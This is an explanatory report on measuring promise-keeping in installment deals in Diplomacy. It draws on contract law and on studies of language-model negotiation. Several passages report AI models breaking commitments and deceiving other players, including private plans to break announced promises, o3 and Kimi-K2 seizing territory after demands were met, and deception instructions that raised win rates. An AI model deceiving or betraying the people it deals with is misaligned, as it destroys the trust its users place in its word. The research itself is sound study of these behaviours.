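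A party can also breach a contract before its performance is due. If it clearly states that it won't perform, or deliberately makes itself unable to, the other party can generally treat this "anticipatory repudiation" as an immediate breach. This closes the loophole in the validity test, because England's departure from Norway would count against it in Spring 1902 even if it had never promised to hold there. The law excuses some promises that unexpected events make impracticable, but not if the party caused the problem.

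A rumour from France does not count as a repudiation by Germany, but England could respond to it by asking Germany for assurance that it will perform. Section 2-609 of the Code allows this when a party has reasonable grounds for worry. While it waits, that party may suspend any performance for which it hasn't already received the agreed return. England received Germany's support a year ago, so it could not hold back its repayment in the meantime.

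Contract law is least helpful when both sides must perform at the same moment. Each party's duty then normally depends on the other performing or offering to perform, so if neither offers, neither can complain of a breach. Hvitved's model instead treats both parties to such a barter as in breach. A buyer and a seller can meet and hold out the money and the goods, but Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and can offer only another promise beforehand. A Diplomacy referee should therefore record a breach by both players when neither performs.

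### How one wrong verdict becomes a feud

Suppose England and Germany plan to keep exchanging favours, one each Fall. In Fall 1902 England orders its support, but Russia cuts it. Germany counts a favour only if it succeeds, while England counts any favour that was ordered. Each believes in withholding one favour for every favour it doesn't receive.

| Fall | Whose turn to help | What happens | How Germany sees it | How England sees it |
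|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | England | England orders the support; Russia cuts it | England defected | England kept its promise |
| 1903 | Germany | Germany withholds its support | A fair answer | Germany defected first |
| 1904 | England | England withholds its support | England defected again | A fair answer |
| 1905 | Germany | Germany withholds its support | A fair answer | Germany defected again |

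Neither power wants to cheat, and each limits itself to a mild response, but they never help each other again. If a favour sets the giver back one percentage point and gains the receiver four, each missed favour leaves the two of them three points worse off in total.

A shared procedure would have prevented the quarrel, because both powers would have agreed that nobody broke the deal in 1902. It also limits the damage if one power makes a mistake. If Germany wrongly withholds its support in 1903, England may retaliate once in 1904. Both powers record the retaliation as permitted, so Germany does not retaliate in turn and gives its support again in 1905. The powers lose two favours instead of all the remaining ones.

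A false accusation is likely over a long series of installments, even if it is rare in any one of them. If each installment independently has a 5% chance of leading to a false accusation, the players have about a 60% chance of getting through ten installments without one (0.95 to the tenth power).

A wrong verdict does more harm when the punishment is harsher. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents keep trying to hurt a power that has broken a contract with them, so a single wrong verdict could leave two of them trying to hurt each other for the rest of the game. That risk was small in their one-turn contracts, but it is larger in a deal with excuses and conditions, so an agent should be sure of its verdict before it punishes this harshly.

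### Clauses that settle the argument in advance

Most of these disputes come from something that the players left unsaid. A few sentences in the original deal would settle them:

| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Each power owes the orders listed, whether or not they succeed. | Russia cuts England's support, or France keeps England out of Belgium |
| Until it has repaid Germany, England keeps a fleet in Norway. Moving it away is a breach in the turn when it moves. | England makes its own promise impossible |
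| If another power drives that fleet out, England retreats to the Skagerrak if it can and gives the support from there. If it cannot, the debt moves to Fall 1903. | Russia takes Norway |
| A serious breach releases the other power from promises due in later turns, but not from those due in the same turn. | Both powers cheat at once |
| Withholding a support, leaving Norway or Denmark early, and attacking the other's units or centres are serious breaches. Nothing else is. | A power uses a trivial lapse to escape a large debt |
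| A power that considers itself released must say so before it next writes orders. | A power brings up an old grievance after refusing to pay |
| A warning about the other power's plans releases nobody. | England attacks on a false report |
| A power may withhold one favour for each one wrongly withheld from it, and this is not a breach. | Each side treats the other's response as a new attack |

Under the fifth clause, Germany's attempt to enter the North Sea is a serious breach because its fleet tried to leave Denmark early, even though it bounced. If England and Germany prefer to forgive failed moves like that, the clause should say that a breach occurs only if the fleet leaves Denmark.

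The notice clause should account for when players can talk. They can talk between the Spring and Fall turns, so England has time to announce that it considers itself released by something Germany did in Spring. They cannot talk before the Winter builds, so after a Fall breach the clause should let the injured power wait until the talks before the next Spring turn.

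## Measuring installment deals in language-model games

Clauses like these are useful only if the referee can tell what the players agreed to. Language models negotiate in ordinary English, so someone first has to translate their messages into terms a program can check. A mistake in that translation can change the verdict as easily as a bad rule for assigning blame can.

### From messages to a contract record

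Suppose England and Germany make their deal through the following messages. In Fall 1901, England asks for support from Ruhr into Belgium and adds, "I'll owe you one." Germany agrees to give it if England helps it into Sweden next year. England answers, "Sure, Norway can do that." In Spring 1902, Germany suggests that they both sit still for now and use the fleet in Denmark to take Sweden in the Fall. England agrees. Shortly before the Fall orders, England adds that it will help unless Russia threatens Norway. Germany does not reply.

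The record of each promise needs to include the parties, the promised act, the due date, any condition, the acceptances and any later changes. The messages contain only part of this information.

| Words | What they leave open | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll owe you one" | The act and the date | An open favour from England to Germany |
| "next year" | Spring or Fall | Due by the end of Fall 1902 |
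| "Norway can do that" | Which German unit will attack | Support from Norway into Sweden, attacking unit unknown |
| "sit still" | Two hold orders, or a general truce | Both fleets hold in Spring 1902; truce unclear |
| "in the Fall", "from Denmark" | Nothing important | New due date and attacking unit |
| "unless Russia threatens Norway" | What counts as a threat | A proposed change that Germany has not accepted |

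By Fall 1902, England's main promise looks like this:

```
debtor:     England
creditor:   Germany
act:        fleet NWY supports fleet DEN to SWE
due:        Fall 1902
condition:  Germany gave its support in Fall 1901
accepted:   by both, Fall 1901
changes:    date and attacking fleet settled, Spring 1902 (both accepted)
            exception if Russia threatens Norway, Fall 1902 (not accepted)
```

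Germany's "if" needs the most careful reading. The condition is that England promises support, not that it gives the support, which it cannot do until 1902. England therefore meets the condition as soon as it replies "Sure".

The open favour can also cause an error, because a program that keeps it alongside the promise about Sweden will count England as owing two supports in return for one. England's last message poses a different risk. If silence counted as consent, a debtor could excuse itself by sending a similar message just before every deadline.

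O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, used GPT-5.2 to extract deals from a simplified version of the board game Risk, in which four players make private, non-binding agreements. Their instructions let the model label the timing of most promises as this turn, next turn, when possible, or unspecified. The model must copy the exact words that support each entry. It may record a promise of troops only if the player gives a number, so "I have your back" counts as zero troops and gets the status "unclear". This strict rule keeps the model from inventing promises, but it also means that "I'll owe you one" creates no debt. For installment deals, it would be better to record the unclear favour and check whether the players later agree on the details.

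People make deferred deals in equally loose terms. In one recorded human game, Italy offered to leave Marseilles open if Germany would use an army in Burgundy to help Italy take it that Fall. Germany had no army in Burgundy yet but answered, "Will do." In the Fall, Germany apologised that it could not help and said it should have supported its own move into Burgundy. Whether Germany had an excuse depends on how many of its orders the referee may reconsider.

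### What annotated games offer

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* shows that players rarely state their intended actions in full. Annotators went through 8,878 utterances from human games and recorded any intended actions in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to whom. About half the utterances contained no intended action. Of the other 4,466, only 598 (13%) were complete. The rest left out details such as a unit's type, place or country, or agreed to something without naming it.

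The annotators could fill some of these gaps because they saw the sender, the recipient, the season and the board. They could also mark conditions, which a deal in installments needs. In one of their examples, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and promises support. The annotators could work out from the board that England's fleet in Norway would support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden.

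The researchers trained a parser on these annotations and used it to look for broken commitments in 24 games between people and Cicero. If a player promised a move and did not order it that turn, the program counted a broken commitment. Experts then checked about 4,800 messages. The program had flagged 39, of which 20 were real broken commitments, and had missed another eight, for a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71.

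Some errors came from misread sentences. The program also looked back only one message, so it missed promises that players reached through a longer discussion, and it would miss a deal made a year earlier. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a related method that looks for deceptive proposals by estimating what would happen if both players followed them. It uses only messages that request a specific order and looks one step ahead, so it would work better on Germany's request for support in Fall 1902 than on the original bargain.

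By this count, people broke a commitment in 1.5% of their messages to other people, and Cicero did so in 0.76% of its messages to people. These figures look small because the total includes every message, even small talk, so they cannot be compared with the share of promises that a player breaks.

The human players also marked their own outgoing messages as true, false or neutral, a method from It Takes Two, an earlier collection of human games. They marked 318 of 7,395 messages as lies. In a sample from four games, experts found 16 broken commitments, and the senders had marked only three of those messages as lies. Of the 75 messages that senders marked as lies in that sample, 72 broke no commitment to a move. Many lies concerned relationships between players, and some players meant what they wrote but later changed their minds.

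Labels like these would be valuable for a deferred deal because orders alone can't show whether a broken promise was sincere. England may sincerely promise Sweden in 1901 and then decide to keep its fleet at home in 1902, or it may never intend to repay, and the orders are the same in both cases. But a sender's label cannot replace the contract record, because an honest promise can still be broken.

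Researchers also can't skip extraction by giving a model the raw messages and asking it to predict the orders. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that messages raised a small trained model's accuracy in predicting other players' Diplomacy orders only from 47.0% to 47.9%. The model received only the current phase's messages, so it had no record of what players owed each other from the year before.

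### The promise study in *Democratizing Diplomacy*

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play full games of Diplomacy with negotiation. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used only the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with the orders that immediately followed and judged whether France had kept it.

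Mean betrayal rates ran from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The type of promise made a large difference:

| Share of promises broken | Support | Joint attack | Defence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |

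Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks more often than the other models, but this explains little of its high overall rate. With Gemini's mix of promises, that rate would still be about 48%.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Some of the broken support promises may also have been failed attempts to help. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but support requires an order that exactly matches another player's move. The software listed supports for a model's own units, but the model had to work out supports for other powers' units itself. In the researchers' main benchmark, the game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid.

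To check the judging, the researchers gave 50 messages to three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings. The copies agreed 84% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 68% agreement. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.5, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes.

Human experts would provide a more independent check. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with three experts on 128 messages. The models labelled tactics such as reasoning and reassurance rather than promises. On average, they agreed with the experts moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers did. Clear instructions and examples improved agreement. A similar test for contract records should score each field separately, since a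 judge may be good at spotting promises but bad at dating them.

### What an immediate check does to later installments

This method would mishandle England's promise about Sweden. For Fall 1901, the first judge would probably identify a promise of support. The second judge would then check England's orders for that turn and find no support into Sweden. Even if it took the words "next year" into account, it could answer only "kept" or "broken", with no option for a promise that is not due yet.

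| What happens | Likely result of the immediate check | Result from the contract record |
|---|---|---|
| England promises Sweden in Fall 1901 and gives the support in Fall 1902 | Broken in Fall 1901 | Kept |
| England repeats the promise in Spring and Fall 1902, then gives the support | Broken twice, kept once | One promise, kept |
| England says nothing more about Sweden and withholds the support in Fall 1902 | No promise to check that Fall | Breach by England |
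| Germany leaves Denmark in Spring 1902; England repeats its promise in the Fall, then withholds the support | Broken by England | First defection by Germany |

In the second row, England repays in full but still gets a betrayal rate of 67%. In the last row, England has a good reason to refuse. The first judge can label a promise "conditional", but the second has to decide from the sender's actions whether the sender kept it. The second judge can note that a player broke its word under pressure, but it has no label for a player whose partner broke the deal first. Recording only one promise also loses part of the offer when England proposes both a truce this Spring and support next Fall.

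Duffy and colleagues also describe two games in which the important breach came later. In Fall 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied in full, but France invaded in Spring 1908, three movement turns after the demand. A judge that read only the Fall 1906 orders could not have detected the invasion.

In the other game, o3 played Russia and demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2's Turkey in exchange for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave way. The next turn, Russia secured Constantinople and also moved to capture Ankara. Turkey had kept its side of the deal first and received nothing in return, which is the same danger Germany faces after Belgium.

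A model may also default because it has forgotten what it promised. The software warned models that they would not see the full negotiation log when writing their orders, so they had to pass on anything important in a summary. A promise about next year must be carried through several of these summaries. Researchers could test for forgetting by showing half the models their outstanding obligations before each turn. If those models fulfilled them much more often than the others, forgetting would explain part of the default rate.

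### Figures from 2026

The most recent rates of kept agreements come from simpler games. O'Neill and colleagues checked agreements against later actions in *Cooperate to Compete*. Human players kept 65.4% of their agreements and a group of six language models kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, clearly more than the human players.

The models promised to send troops to an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did, so favours of this kind may be more common in games between models. When the researchers told agents to stay with one partner, the share of agreements kept rose from 70.6% to 77.0%, which fits the idea that future cooperation gives a player a reason to repay. When they encouraged agents to deceive, the share fell only to 62.2%. These agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, so they gained more than they lost by breaking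 a few more agreements.

The timing rules in this study let a program check promises for later turns, so its figures are more relevant to installment deals than those from *Democratizing Diplomacy*. The study still counts each agreement separately, so a player that refuses to help because its partner has already cheated gets the same mark as a player that cheats first.

Two other studies measured promises that were due immediately. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games. The experimenters assigned each model a public announcement, and the models departed from it in 56.6% of cases. Since the models had not chosen the announcements, this is weak evidence about promises they would make themselves.

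In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let three models write their own announcements in groups of five over ten rounds. The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the time the models had stated in a private plan that they intended to break them.

A raw rate of broken promises doesn't distinguish cheating from deviations that help the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, copies of Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

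Researchers could use the private plans to study a deal like England's, but they would need two. A plan from Fall 1901, when England accepted Germany's help, would indicate whether England meant to return the favor, and one from Fall 1902, when the favor was due, would show what England intended by then.

Language models can keep a promise made in an earlier round. In one case from *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that compete for working time, an agent had promised to give way to another in a future tie. When the two tied again in round 4, the first agent recalled the promise and gave way. A single case doesn't show how often agents keep such promises, but this debt has the same basic form as England's, except that it falls due at a tie instead of on a date.

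*Empty Commitments* (2026) separates promises that an agent breaks from promises it could never have performed. A Diplomacy log should also record the two separately. If England promises that an army in London will support a move into Sweden, the promise is empty when it is made, because London does not border Sweden.

### Measures for deals in installments

Researchers can replace the single betrayal rate with three figures:

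```
performance rate     = installments performed / installments due
first-defection rate = deals in which the power defected first
                       / deals in which it had an installment due
cut-off share        = installments still owed when the game or a party's part in it ends
                       / all installments promised
```

An installment counts as due if its date has arrived, its condition holds, and the power has no excuse or release. The first two figures can differ because a power may break several installments of one deal. The third covers installments that never reached their due date.

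The invented log below covers eight deals in one game. In each, England's partner had to help first.

| Deal | Partner's help | England's later part | Status of England's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Germany | Given in Fall 1901 | Gives support in Fall 1902 | Performed |
| 2. France | Given in Spring 1902 | Gives support in Fall 1902 | Performed |
| 3. Russia | Given in Fall 1902 | Moves its fleet away in Spring 1903 and gives no support in the Fall | Two breaches |
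| 4. Germany | Withheld in Fall 1903 | Gives no support in Fall 1904 | Released |
| 5. Italy | Given in Fall 1903 | Cannot give support in Fall 1904 because Russia has taken its fleet's province | Excused |
| 6. France | Given in Fall 1904 | Gives support in Fall 1905 | Performed |
| 7. Italy | Given in Fall 1905 | Owes support in Fall 1907, but Italy loses its last centre in 1906 | Cut off |
| 8. Germany | Given in Fall 1907 | Owes support in Fall 1908, but the game ends after 1907 | Cut off |

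England owed nine installments, because the deal with Russia had two. A simple search for the promised orders finds three, so it gives these results beside the new measures:

| Measure for England | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw broken-promise rate | 6 missing of 9 promised | 67% |
| Performance rate | 3 performed of 5 due | 60% |
| First-defection rate | 1 of 4 deals | 25% |
| Cut-off share | 2 of 9 promised | 22% |

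England performed most of what fell due and defected first in only one deal, though the raw rate makes it look like a player that usually cheats. A judge that checked only the orders right after each promise would misjudge England even more, because none of the eight promised supports was due that soon.

The partners performed seven of their eight installments, or 88%, compared with England's 60%. Researchers should report the two rates separately, because only England's rate measures how a player behaves after its partner has helped it.

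Cut-off debts should be reported separately. England's performance rate would be three in seven (43%) if it would have broken both of its cut-off debts, and five in seven (71%) if it would have performed both. Reporting this range is safer than dropping the two debts, which assumes that England would have treated them like the others.

The score also depends on who eliminated Italy. If England took Italy's last centre, it made its own repayment impossible, so the referee should count a breach. England's performance rate would then fall to 50% (three in six) and its first-defection rate would rise to 40% (two in five). If another power eliminated Italy, England has not breached the deal, although Italy still got nothing in return for its help.

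The end of the game can also bias measures of repayment. England may win in Fall 1907 partly because of the help Germany gave that turn. The software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* also gives models the game's final year, so they can predict when a partner will stop being useful. Researchers should report repayment separately for debts due in the last year or two, and could hide the final year in some games to see whether repayment improves.

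Researchers need many deals to estimate these rates precisely. If England performs three of five installments, a standard 95% confidence interval for its performance rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Deals in the same game also affect one another, since a player that breaks one may find nobody willing to sign the next. Researchers should therefore compare whole games rather than treat each installment as a separate trial.
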